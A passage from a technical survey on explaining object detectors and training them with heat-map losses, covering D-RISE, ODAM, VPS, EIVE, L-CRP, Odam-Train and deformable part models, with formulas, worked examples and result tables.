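D-RISE can explain an object that the detector missed. The target in the formula can be any box and label, including one that a person supplies, whereas a gradient method needs an actual output to start from. Petsiuk and colleagues applied D-RISE to a backpack that the detector had failed to report. The map had high values on the straps, which suggests that the detector had picked up the relevant features and discarded the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. For an umbrella whose predicted box was too large, they subtracted the map for the correct box from the map for the predicted one and found that the handle had caused the detector to extend the box.

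D-RISE's main drawback is that it is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, although one set of runs serves every detection in the image. It also does badly when there are few classes. On CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowds in which "person" is the only class, Zhao and Chan found that the hottest pixel in its heatmap fell on the right person only 1.5% of the time. With a single class, the class term in the similarity is always 1, so it can't help match candidates to the detection being explained.

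### ODAM: keeping the gradients in place

Zhao and Chan kept Grad-CAM's gradients but dropped the averaging over the whole map. Their method, ODAM, gives every position its own weight:

w_k = Φ(∂Y/∂A_k)

H = ReLU(Σ_k w_k ∘ A_k)

Here A_k is all of channel k, ∘ multiplies two maps position by position, and Φ is a slight Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the detected object. Zhao and Chan added the blur because raw gradients are noisy.

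In the example with two people, the gradients are 0, 0.8, 0, 0. A blur that leaves half of each value in place and moves a quarter to each side turns them into 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0. Multiplying by the channel's values gives a heat map of 0, 2, 0, 0, with no heat on the other person. If that person had stood at the third position, it would have received 0.2 × 5 = 1, half as much heat as the target. The wider the blur, the closer ODAM comes to Grad-CAM. In crowds, some heat does leak onto other people, and Zhao and Chan try to reduce this with a training loss called Odam-Train.

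Y can be any output with a gradient, so ODAM can produce one map for the class score and one for each of the four box coordinates. Zhao and Chan observed that the class maps tended to highlight the middle of the object and the coordinate maps its extent. This helps with the ambiguous bright hoof in DETR's attention maps, because an engineer can check whether ODAM highlights the hoof in the class map, the map for the lower edge, or both. In FCOS, however, the coordinates are distances from a point inside the object, and ReLU keeps only positive influences, so the coordinate maps show what pushed an edge outwards but not what held it in.

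Applying the same formula to the difference between two class scores, Y = z_c − z_r, would map the evidence that distinguishes class c from its rival r, with no extra computation.

### The comparison in 2023

Zhao and Chan compared the methods on COCO with FCOS, explaining only objects whose predicted box overlapped the real one with an IoU above 0.9. ODAM scored slightly better than D-RISE on deletion (72.68 against 73.35, lower is better) and clearly better on insertion (50.33 against 43.35, higher is better). About 73.1% of ODAM's heat fell inside the box, against 17.4% for D-RISE. An ODAM map took about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE needed about 3 minutes per image with 5,000 masks.

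ODAM and D-RISE are nearly tied on deletion, but their energy scores differ by a factor of four. D-RISE maps assign some heat to every pixel, which probably explains part of this difference. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels from hottest to coldest, so adding the same amount of heat to every pixel doesn't affect them, but it does lower the energy score. Zhao and Chan also measured only the detector's confidence, which their ODAM maps explained, while a D-RISE map explains the box and the class together.

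ODAM did not lead on insertion in every test. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) retested both methods on FCOS, measuring confidence multiplied by IoU. D-RISE was slightly ahead on insertion (0.442 against 0.427) and ODAM slightly ahead on deletion (0.050 against 0.057). With confidence alone, D-RISE still led on insertion for FCOS, but ODAM led for YOLOv3 and SSD. The evidence that ODAM is faster is much stronger than the evidence that it is more faithful.

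### Getting more from each masked image

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduced the number of masks. Their method, usually called D-HSIC when applied to detectors, replaces the weighted sum with a measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For p masked images, the estimate for one patch is

HSIC = tr(K C L C)/(p − 1)²

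K is a p by p table that compares the state of the patch, visible or hidden, in every pair of masked images. L compares the detector's outputs for the same pairs, C subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. The value is high when images with the patch in the same state also tend to produce similar outputs.

D-HSIC explained YOLOv4 detections on COCO in 34 seconds, using 764 masked images on a 7 by 7 grid. D-RISE took 155 seconds with 5,000 masked images. D-HSIC had a better insertion score (0.658 against 0.634) but a worse deletion score (0.088 against 0.074). When YOLOv4 labelled a zebra as a cat, D-HSIC's heatmap highlighted a real cat in the corner of the picture, which D-RISE failed to highlight even with many more samples.

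HSIC is never negative, so the map doesn't show whether a highlighted patch helped or hurt the detection. The method can also measure the interaction between two patches, by subtracting each patch's own HSIC from the HSIC of the pair. This addresses redundant evidence, such as a bicycle's two wheels. When Novello and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, the interaction between a puma's left and right whiskers scored 9.2, more than the highest-scoring single patch (8.2).

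Shapley values, from game theory, treat combinations more thoroughly by averaging what a patch adds to the score over every possible set of other visible patches. *BSED* (2023) applies them to detectors, but the exact calculation takes on the order of 2ⁿ detector runs for n patches. A 7 by 7 grid would need more than 10¹⁴ runs, so practical versions approximate the values. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) adds a term for interactions, on the grounds that a ranking by Shapley values alone can overlook background patches that contribute only in combination with other patches.

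### Visual Precision Search

Chen and colleagues choose what to hide instead of hiding it at random. Visual Precision Search (VPS) cuts the image into 100 small regions that follow its colours and edges. Starting from an empty set S, it repeatedly adds the region that most increases

F(S) = s(only S visible) + 1 − s(everything except S visible)

where s is the highest product of confidence and IoU with the target box among all the candidate boxes. The first term rewards regions that are enough for the detection, and the rest rewards regions that the detection can't do without. The order in which regions join the set, and how much each one changes F, determine their heat.

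To rank 100 regions, VPS scores 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 candidate sets, using two masked images for each. Unlike D-RISE, it has to repeat the search for every detection.

Chen and colleagues designed VPS for detectors built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on both images and text. One such detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects named in a text prompt. With Grounding DINO on COCO, VPS reached an insertion score of 0.546, compared with 0.441 for D-RISE and 0.310 for ODAM. Chen and colleagues attribute ODAM's low score to the way the model mixes text and image information, which affects the gradients. On deletion, where lower is better, VPS scored only slightly better than D-RISE (0.038 compared with 0.040).

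These results are less impressive than they look, because the two terms of F are nearly the same as the insertion and deletion tests and are computed with the same s. When Chen and colleagues removed the first term, the insertion score fell from 0.546 to 0.363. When they removed the second, the deletion score rose from 0.038 to 0.080. The search is still useful because it finds small sets of regions that can sustain a detection or, when removed, destroy it.

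The tests on mistakes are more informative. Chen and colleagues took objects that Grounding DINO had misclassified, revealed the image gradually in the order given by each heat map, and checked whether the detector ever got the object right while only a limited area was visible. On COCO, it did so in 69.7% of cases with VPS, 50.3% with D-RISE and 33.0% with ODAM. The rate was 38.4% even with Grad-CAM, which can hardly tell one object from another, so many of these mistakes disappear when almost any part of the image is hidden. The difference between VPS and Grad-CAM suggests that VPS located the distracting regions, which were often in the background.

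### Newer detectors and a 2026 comparison

Xiang and colleagues compared these methods on five pretrained detection transformers and added their own, EIVE, which uses the cross-attention weights that a transformer already computes. EIVE was not used to train these detectors, although the paper contrasts it with post-hoc methods. It picks the object query whose final prediction best matches the target and fuses that query's attention maps from the six decoder layers, favouring locations where attention stays high from layer to layer. The results below are for Deformable-DETR on COCO, with 2,000 masks for D-RISE and 50 regions for VPS.

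| Method | Insertion, class (higher is better) | Deletion, class (lower is better) | Pointing game | Energy in box | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.087 | 0.464 | 20% | 13% | 0.20 |
| ODAM | 0.273 | 0.332 | 75% | 30% | 0.23 |
| D-RISE | 0.270 | 0.320 | 69% | 10% | 42 |
| VPS | 0.310 | 0.314 | 33% | 21% | 111 |
| EIVE | 0.387 | 0.321 | 99.6% | 92% | 0.08 |

Apart from Grad-CAM, the methods' deletion scores are within 0.02 of each other, even though they locate the evidence in very different places. EIVE has a clearer lead on insertion and is also the fastest.

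The localisation scores depend heavily on the set-up. ODAM puts 30% of its heat in the box here, compared with 73.1% in Zhao and Chan's test. The two tests used different detectors and different layers. Xiang and colleagues took the gradients at the last stage of the backbone, while Zhao and Chan used a later part of the network that combines feature maps of several resolutions. VPS scores 33% on the pointing game here, compared with 98.9% in its own paper, which used a different detector and twice as many regions. With the same detector and attention weights, EIVE's energy score is 75% when the six attention maps are simply averaged and 92% with its full method of fusing the layers.

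Xiang and colleagues also examined mistakes in which DETR drew an accurate box but chose the wrong class. DETR called a container a cup when its attention covered the handle and a bowl when its attention fell on the overall shape. DETR plausibly uses the handle to tell cups from bowls, but these are selected examples, and attention alone can't confirm it.

### From places to concepts

A heat map shows where the evidence for a detection is, but the viewer has to guess what that evidence is. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) add in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that a detector's heat map often just resembles the box the detector has already drawn. Their method, L-CRP, splits the map into contributions from individual channels and treats each channel as a concept.

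It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score of one box and passes that score backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and z_j is the total. A unit with a relevance of 6 that received 2 from one unit and 1 from another passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Repeating this down to the pixels gives an ordinary heat map. To get the map for one concept, L-CRP passes back the relevance of only one channel in a chosen layer.

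The channels have no names, so Dreyer and colleagues collect the images in which a channel's relevance was highest, crop out the relevant parts, and leave a person to interpret them. One channel in YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture found in the water around boats, the feathers of birds and the blankets on beds.

One test of faithfulness switched off channels in order of relevance and measured the change in the class score. The score changed more than when the most active channels were switched off first. A channel may be active because of some other object in the image, so activity is a poor guide to which channels a particular detection used.

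They then gave each concept a context score, the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's box. As a check, they replaced backgrounds with noise or flat colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. The two measures correlated at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6.

The scores revealed that YOLOv6 was using dog concepts to detect frisbees, presumably because dogs often appear with frisbees in photographs. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog from one picture, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% on average in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The average effect is modest but large enough to change some detections. Surfboard detections depended on person concepts more than person detections depended on surfboard concepts. In the training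 images, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, while only 5% of people appear with a surfboard.

The method leaves many concepts for a person to interpret. With the variant that Dreyer and colleagues consider a good compromise between faithfulness and simplicity, covering 80% of the relevance takes about 18% of the channels in YOLOv6 and 42% in YOLOv5. In a layer of 512 channels, 18% is about 90 concepts.

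### Auditing a detector that someone else built

None of these methods reduces the detector's accuracy or requires retraining or access to its training data. An engineer can apply several methods to one detection, or investigate a new question years later.

The methods differ in the access they need. Grad-CAM, ODAM and L-CRP require the network itself, and EIVE requires its attention weights. D-RISE, D-HSIC and VPS need only inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor can use them on a proprietary model, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out. However, VPS works best when the detector returns its low-confidence candidates, because otherwise the search gets no signal until a box crosses the confidence threshold. Florence-2, a foundation model that writes out its boxes as text, gives no confidence scores, so Chen and colleagues had to guide the search by IoU alone.

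*PIEDet* (2026), which presents a detector with built-in explanations, argues that a procedure separate from the detector's decision process can't easily guarantee a faithful map. An auditor can partly get around this by testing the explanation, as Dreyer and colleagues did when they removed the dog and ran the detector again. The detector then missed the frisbee, which shows that the dog mattered in that photograph, whether or not the original map was faithful. The test doesn't show that the map included everything else that mattered.

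## Adding a loss on the heat map during training

Discovering that a detector uses dogs to find frisbees doesn't change how the detector works. One possible remedy is to train it with a joint objective whose second term grows when the heat map highlights the wrong place. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, and much of the evidence about whether it works still comes from classifiers.

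### Why the loss needs second derivatives

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss. The heat map must therefore be a differentiable function of the weights, and fast enough to recompute at every step. Computation time alone rules out masking methods such as D-RISE, since every training step would need thousands of runs of the detector. A gradient map takes only one extra backward pass through the network. But it is already a derivative of the score with respect to the pixels or features, so training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights.

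Take a toy detector with one input from the boat, x₁, and one from the water, x₂:

z = a·x₁ + b·c·x₂

The weights b and c sit in successive layers. The gradient at the water is ∂z/∂x₂ = bc, and a simple penalty is its square, (bc)². Training reduces the penalty using its derivatives with respect to b and c, which are 2bc² and 2b²c. With b = 2 and c = 3, the gradient at the water is 6 and the two derivatives are 36 and 24. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers b to 1.64 and c to 2.76, which reduces the gradient at the water to about 4.5.

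This score is linear in x₂, so a smaller gradient means that the toy detector relies less on water. In a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current image, so shrinking it gives a much weaker guarantee that the detector relies less on water.

### Penalising gradients in marked regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used such a penalty to correct classifiers that had learned a misleading cue. (Drucker and Le Cun had penalised all input gradients in 1992, to help networks generalise.) Their loss is

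L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y is the true label and ŷ is the predicted probability of class k for image n. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if a person marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes large weights θ.

The loss shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions but doesn't enlarge them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and that it should often be small when the classifier is confident.

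They also found that penalising gradients of log probabilities worked better than penalising gradients of probabilities. This may be because the gradient of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the probability of "boat" is σ(w(x − 0.5)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and x is 1 with water and 0 without. With w = 4, the probability is 0.88 with water and 0.12 without, and its gradient at x = 1 is 0.42. With w = 20, the classifier depends almost completely on the water, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.0009, so a penalty on it would favour the worse classifier. The gradient of the summed log probabilities grows in size from 3 to 20, so penalising it favours the classifier that depends less on the water.

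In one experiment, each training image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a random corner, and the shade of the square revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

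Another test used tiny images that two rules classified equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising gradients at the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, with as few as 50 annotated images if every training batch contained some of them.

Accuracy on the altered test images shows that the network stopped using the square, so these results don't depend on trusting a heat map. But the network had only two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, and the experimenters knew exactly where the misleading cue was.

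### Guiding classifiers with bounding boxes

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, moved to photographs, training classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014 and using bounding boxes to mark where the heat should go. They compared four losses, which the table applies to the two heat maps of the boat on the three-by-four grid. All but the energy loss first divide the map by its highest value.

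| Loss (lower is better) | What it penalises | Map on the water | Map on the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | Any difference from a map that fills the box evenly | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Low heat inside the box | infinite | 0.26 |
| RRR* | Heat outside the box | 1.38 | 0.04 |
| Energy | A low share of heat inside the box | −0.11 | −0.89 |

RRR* is a version of the penalty from Ross and colleagues that works with any differentiable map. The energy loss is the negative of the energy score.

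All four losses are lower for the map on the boat, although in that example the map on the water was the accurate one. But training can lower the loss only by changing the model's weights, and the hope is that a model with the new weights will use the boat.

Rao and colleagues found that the energy loss gave the best compromise between accuracy and energy score, and that L₁ gave the best overlap between map and box. This is unsurprising, since each loss nearly matches the measure on which it did best. More usefully, they found that the energy loss works even with imprecise boxes. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% hardly affected its results but clearly worsened those of L₁, which trains the model to fill the whole box with heat. Using boxes for just 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, raised the energy score by up to 23 points and lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by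 0.3 points.

Second derivatives slow training, particularly when the map is pixel-level and the calculation runs through the whole network. Rao and colleagues computed the loss at a middle layer instead and got similar pixel-level maps 1.7 times as fast. They also guided only one randomly chosen class per image at each step.

Some guided models became more accurate, but improving the placement of the heat generally lowered accuracy. Rao and colleagues explain that the test photographs contain the same helpful context as the training photographs, so a model that stops using context loses useful information.

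The advantage appears when the context changes. In the Waterbirds-100 training images, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land, while the test images include both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. With boxes for 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and L₁ raised it to 51.1%. So the loss changed what the classifier used, though the classifier trained with the energy loss still got 44% of those birds wrong.

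How well the heat is placed can also change independently of accuracy. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) compared several explanation losses on medical images and found that the choice of loss clearly changed the maps but had almost no effect on test accuracy.

### Odam-Train

In a crowd, boxes overlap, so heat inside the right box can still fall on the wrong person. Zhao and Chan therefore designed a loss that compares heat maps with each other. Their method, Odam-Train, computes an ODAM map for the confidence score of every prediction assigned to a real object during training. It resizes the maps to a common size and groups them by object. In each group, the reference map, H_best, is the map of the prediction whose box has the highest IoU with the object's real box.

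The comparison uses cosine similarity, cos(H, H′) = H·H′/(‖H‖‖H′‖). ODAM maps have no negative values, so the cosine runs from 0 for maps with no heat in common to 1 for maps with the same pattern. The two losses are

L_con = Σ −log cos(H_best, H_n), for other predictions n of the same object

L_sep = Σ −log(1 − cos(H_best, H_m)), for predictions m of different objects

and the total is L = L_detector + (L_con + L_sep)/N, where N is the number of pairs.

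The consistency loss makes maps of the same object more alike. If two of these maps have a cosine of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105. The separation loss makes maps of different objects less alike. Suppose two people stand side by side, and each map has just two numbers, the heat on the left person and the heat on the right. The maps (3, 1) and (1, 3) each put a quarter of their heat on the wrong person. Their cosine is 6/10 = 0.6, so the loss is −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.916. Maps of about (9.9, 1) and (1, 9.9) put only 9% of their heat on the wrong person, which lowers the cosine to 0.2 and the loss to 0.223.

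Neither formula requires the heat to be on the object. If each person casts a separate shadow, maps that lie entirely on the shadows satisfy both losses. The separation loss penalises shared evidence, such as one stretch of water under two boats.

Computing the gradients one prediction at a time would take too long. For two-stage detectors, Zhao and Chan use each proposal's pooled features so that they can compute all the gradients in one batch. For one-stage detectors, they get the same effect by writing out the gradient calculation as a reversed copy of the detector's head.

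The table compares ODAM maps for FCOS with and without Odam-Train.

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Energy inside the object mask, COCO (higher is better) | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Leakage onto other objects, CrowdHuman (lower is better) | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Leakage onto other objects, COCO (lower is better) | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Insertion, COCO (higher is better) | 50.33 | 46.66 |
| Deletion, COCO (lower is better) | 72.68 | 74.45 |

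The maps became better localised and, in crowds, more specific to one person, but they scored worse on both faithfulness tests. Average precision on CrowdHuman at an IoU of 0.5 changed by at most 0.3 points for both FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

Zhao and Chan's explanation for the trade-off, that separating objects well means not using context, is incomplete. If the detector had stopped using context, a map without context would be faithful, and the scores wouldn't have to fall. They would fall if the detector still used context that its map no longer showed. We can't tell from the scores whether this happened, because the two columns describe different detectors, and the retrained one may respond differently to half-empty images.

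### Using the maps to remove duplicate boxes

Zhao and Chan also use the heat maps in the detector's non-maximum suppression. In a crowd, the ordinary method often deletes the box of a person standing behind another. Their version, Odam-NMS, also measures how similar two boxes' heat maps are, using a normalised correlation. It keeps both boxes if their IoU is at least 0.5 but the correlation is 0.2 or less, and treats them as duplicates if their IoU is below 0.5 but the correlation exceeds 0.8.

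With FCOS on CrowdHuman, this raised average precision from 87.8 to 89.3. The detector found 75.1% of the people whose boxes overlap someone else's by more than 0.5, up from 61.6%. Processing time rose from 0.114 to 0.178 seconds per image. Without Odam-Train, the same thresholds gave an average precision of 87.5 and more false alarms.

This is good evidence that the maps identify which object a prediction belongs to, but weaker evidence that they explain the prediction, because any label that differs from object to object would separate duplicates. An earlier method, FeatureNMS, uses learned vectors that have no meaning to a person, and it reached the same average precision of 89.3 with FCOS, though it did much worse with Faster R-CNN.

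### EIVE and its training loss

Xiang and colleagues avoid second derivatives altogether, because EIVE's heat maps come from cross-attention weights and not from gradients.

EIVE fuses a query's maps from the six decoder layers, weighting each layer by the query's class probability times its IoU at that layer. It computes a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean of the maps, and the final map is the square root of their product. This gives lower values to locations that the query used heavily in only one layer. For example, suppose two equally weighted layers give one location values of 0.4 and 0.1, and another location 0.49 and 0.01. Both locations have an arithmetic mean of 0.25, but their geometric means are 0.20 and 0.07, so their final values are 0.22 and 0.13.

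This produces tidy maps, but it discards a place that the detector did read from. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) found that a single decoder layer often covers only one aspect of an object, which is a reason to combine layers but also to keep what they don't share. EIVE's fusion again beat a plain average on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes (an energy score of 86% against 62%), but Xiang and colleagues compare these fusion methods only on localisation. When they increased the number of layers from one to six for DETR on COCO, insertion improved only from 0.224 to 0.229.

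The training loss works on the attention weights before any fusion. For each real object, it takes the query that training has matched to that object and measures how far outside the box its attention falls. The distance d is 0 inside the box and 1 at a point half a box-width beyond the left or right edge. Two functions of d then sort the attention:

ψ = exp(−d²), ρ = (1 − ψ)²

M_rel = Σ α·ψ, M_far = Σ α·ρ

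Here α is the share of attention at each location. The loss for one object in one layer is

−log( M_rel / (M_rel + M_far) )

and the total averages this over objects and layers and adds it to the detection loss with a weight of 1.

If a query puts 60% of its attention inside the box and 40% at d = 1, where ψ = 0.37 and ρ = 0.40, then M_rel = 0.75, M_far = 0.16 and the loss is 0.19. Raising the share inside the box to 90% lowers the loss to 0.04. At d = 0.5, ρ is only 0.05, so the loss barely penalises context next to the object, such as the tap above a sink.

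Xiang and colleagues trained two detectors with and without this loss, on COCO and on ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light. These are the results for the larger of their two image sizes, with mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95:

| Detector and dataset | mAP | Insertion, class | Energy in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAB-DETR, COCO | 40.4 → 40.5 | 0.176 → 0.224 | 80% → 88% |
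| Deformable-DETR, COCO | 38.2 → 39.6 | 0.327 → 0.357 | 79% → 94% |
| DAB-DETR, ExDark | 37.0 → 38.1 | 0.240 → 0.327 | 89% → 95% |
| Deformable-DETR, ExDark | 31.0 → 31.9 | 0.284 → 0.303 | 86% → 93% |

Unlike Odam-Train, the loss improved insertion, and accuracy rose slightly or stayed level. But the table of results has no deletion scores, and EIVE's maps do less well on deletion. On pretrained versions of Deformable-DETR, EIVE beat D-RISE on insertion for Cityscapes (0.235 against 0.171) but lost on deletion (0.156 against 0.142, lower is better). Xiang and colleagues suggest that masking methods highlight broader regions, including context, so deleting those regions removes more evidence. If so, EIVE's maps leave out some context that the detector uses.

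The accuracy gains also call for some caution. The Deformable-DETR that Xiang and colleagues trained for this comparison scored 39.6 on COCO even with the loss, while the pretrained version they explained elsewhere scored 47.0 on larger images. It is unclear whether the loss would help a detector that strong. Results were mixed for small objects, for which context presumably matters most. Accuracy on them fell in all four comparisons for DAB-DETR (on ExDark, from 8.7 to 5.2 at the larger size) but in none for Deformable-DETR.

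### Are attention weights explanations?

EIVE assumes that attention weights show what a prediction relied on. Language model researchers have debated this assumption since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested it on models for text classification and question answering.

"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with leaving words out, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper also replaces the attention weights of a trained model and keeps everything else fixed. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and a very different set emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

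Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from replaced weights. They argued that a model learns its attention together with its other layers, so weights that someone substitutes for a single text don't come from any model that training would produce. They also argued that another possible explanation doesn't make the original one wrong, since attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one.

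In their own tests, they first fixed all attention weights to be equal. This barely hurt accuracy on two news datasets (on one, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so attention there can't explain much. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They then used the learned weights in a simpler model that reads each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model's F1 was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's weights. Weights from a model trained to attend differently gave only 0.503. The original model's attention therefore carried information about which words matter.

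Detection transformers pass the equal-weights test more easily than the news classifiers. If every query gave equal weight to every location, all queries would receive the same average of the image and could hardly place different boxes. Cross-attention therefore matters for where the box goes, but it is less clear that it shows the evidence for the class.

One reason is the encoder. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement with gradients, about 0.65 on the film reviews, when they used a simple encoder that doesn't mix information between words. DETR's encoder mixes information between image locations, so a query can attend to the hull and receive features that describe the water. Another reason is that a feature vector's contribution depends on its length as well as its attention weight. The query receives the weight times the vector, so a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds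 less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2.

EIVE's training loss also resembles the experiment in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to attend differently. For DAB-DETR on COCO, the loss moved a good deal of attention into the box while mAP changed by 0.1. The new detector may rely on different evidence, or the same evidence may now reach the query by another route.

### Does the detector change, or only its map?

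A map loss can fall without the intended change in the detector. The energy loss and Odam-Train's cosines both depend on relative heat. If the toy detector's gradients for the boat and the water are both 6, half the heat is on the boat. Raising the boat's gradient to 54 puts 90% of the heat there, but removing the water still lowers the score by the same amount. Gradients can also vanish inside a network when a hidden unit's response levels off, even though removing the unit's input would switch it off. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to produce misleading maps.

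Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this directly on classifiers. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, which was a coloured patch, a matching background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut predicted the right answer in up to 95% of training images. Some of their losses acted on the heat map, penalising heat outside the clothing or aligning the map with the clothing's outline. Another loss did not act on the map and instead trained the classifier on extra copies of the images with everything but the clothing masked out.

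To measure what a classifier used, they showed it images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

foreground preference = accuracy on clothing only − accuracy on shortcut only

This measure involves no heat map. The map losses moved up to 14 percentage points more heat onto the clothing on average, but raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on masked images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and shifted foreground preference most reliably. It worked best against patches and backgrounds, which a mask can remove, and less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

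Gradient maps, the kind used in the losses, also improved most, while maps from methods that hide parts of the image improved less. In one case, combining all the losses improved accuracy, foreground preference and the position of the heat, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the map had shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier's behaviour had.

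That result is less encouraging than the one on digits with grey squares. Ross and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the gradients, while Dembinsky and colleagues computed their map losses on maps scaled to a fixed total, which may make the first kind of escape easier. Dembinsky and colleagues also used much larger networks. Neither experiment involved a detector.

The same test would work on detectors. An engineer would train one boat detector with the map loss and one without, then test both on boats on water and on the same boats pasted onto trailers in a car park. Suppose both detectors give a boat on water a score of 0.9, and the one trained without the loss gives the boat on a trailer 0.4. If the one trained with the loss gives it 0.8, the loss has reduced its reliance on water. If it also gives 0.4, but its map has moved from the water to the hull, the loss has changed only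 the map. The engineer could also test both detectors on photographs of the water with the boat painted out, where a detector that still reports a boat must be using something other than the boat.

The published insertion scores for Odam-Train and EIVE can't distinguish between these cases, because the insertion test reveals pixels in the order given by the map that the loss has trained. Revealing the same pixels in the same order to both detectors, for example the box first and then its surroundings, would remove that problem.

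## Building a grammar of parts into the detector

A detector trained with a heat-map loss can still compute its class scores from evidence the map leaves out. A more direct remedy is to change the architecture so that the detector divides each object into parts and computes the class score from them, an idea older than deep detectors.

### Deformable part models

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, built detectors from a coarse filter for the whole object and several finer filters for its parts. Each part has a preferred position relative to the whole, and moving it away from that position usually lowers the score:

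score = Σ_{i=0}^{n} F_i · φ(p_i) − Σ_{i=1}^{n} d_i · (dx_i, dy_i, dx_i², dy_i²) + b

The term F_i · φ(p_i) measures how well filter i matches the image at position p_i, and filter 0 covers the whole object. Part i is displaced from its expected position by (dx_i, dy_i). Training sets the penalty weights d_i and the bias b. The detector puts each part where the match minus the displacement penalty is highest. If the penalty is the squared distance, a wheel filter that matches with strength 3 two cells from its expected position contributes 3 − 4 = −1, while a match of strength 2 one cell away contributes 2 − 1 = 1, so the detector chooses the closer position.

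The training images had boxes around whole objects but no labels for parts, so training alternated between placing the parts where the current filters scored best and improving the filters using those placements. Felzenszwalb and colleagues warn that this may need careful initialization, because poor filters can lead to unreasonable placements and training can then settle on a bad model.

Because the score is a sum, it is easy to see what each part contributed. But convolutional detectors soon made explicit parts unnecessary for accuracy. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) compared part models on two kinds of features. With older features that recorded the directions of edges in small patches, adding eight parts raised mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 25.2 to 33.7. With features from a deep network, adding eight parts raised it from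 43.3 to 44.4. A version without explicit parts that let each deep feature shift by a cell reached 45.2.

Each of those deep features covers a patch of 163 by 163 pixels, and some respond to things like a cat's head. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the network's filters may already act as a shared set of parts. R-CNN, the forerunner of Faster R-CNN, had no part model, so any parts it used were hidden in its filters. It reached 58.5 in the same comparison after fine-tuning and box correction.

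### A grammar for cutting up a region

*Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2017) brought back explicit parts, this time to explain detections. *Towards Interpretable Object Detection by Unfolding Latent Structures* (Wu and Song, 2019) revised the design and tested it on a stronger detector. Both versions are two-stage detectors that leave the search for region proposals unchanged. They change how the detector classifies a proposal after laying a grid over it.

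An ordinary head treats the grid as one long list of numbers. The interpretable R-CNN considers many ways of cutting the grid into rectangles and chooses one for each proposal. Write S(x, y, w, h) for the sub-grid whose top left cell is (x, y), with width w and height h. Four rules generate all the possibilities:

1. **Stop:** S(x, y, w, h) becomes a finished part, t(x, y, w, h).
2. **Cut vertically** after l columns: S(x, y, w, h) becomes S(x, y, l, h) and S(x + l, y, w − l, h).
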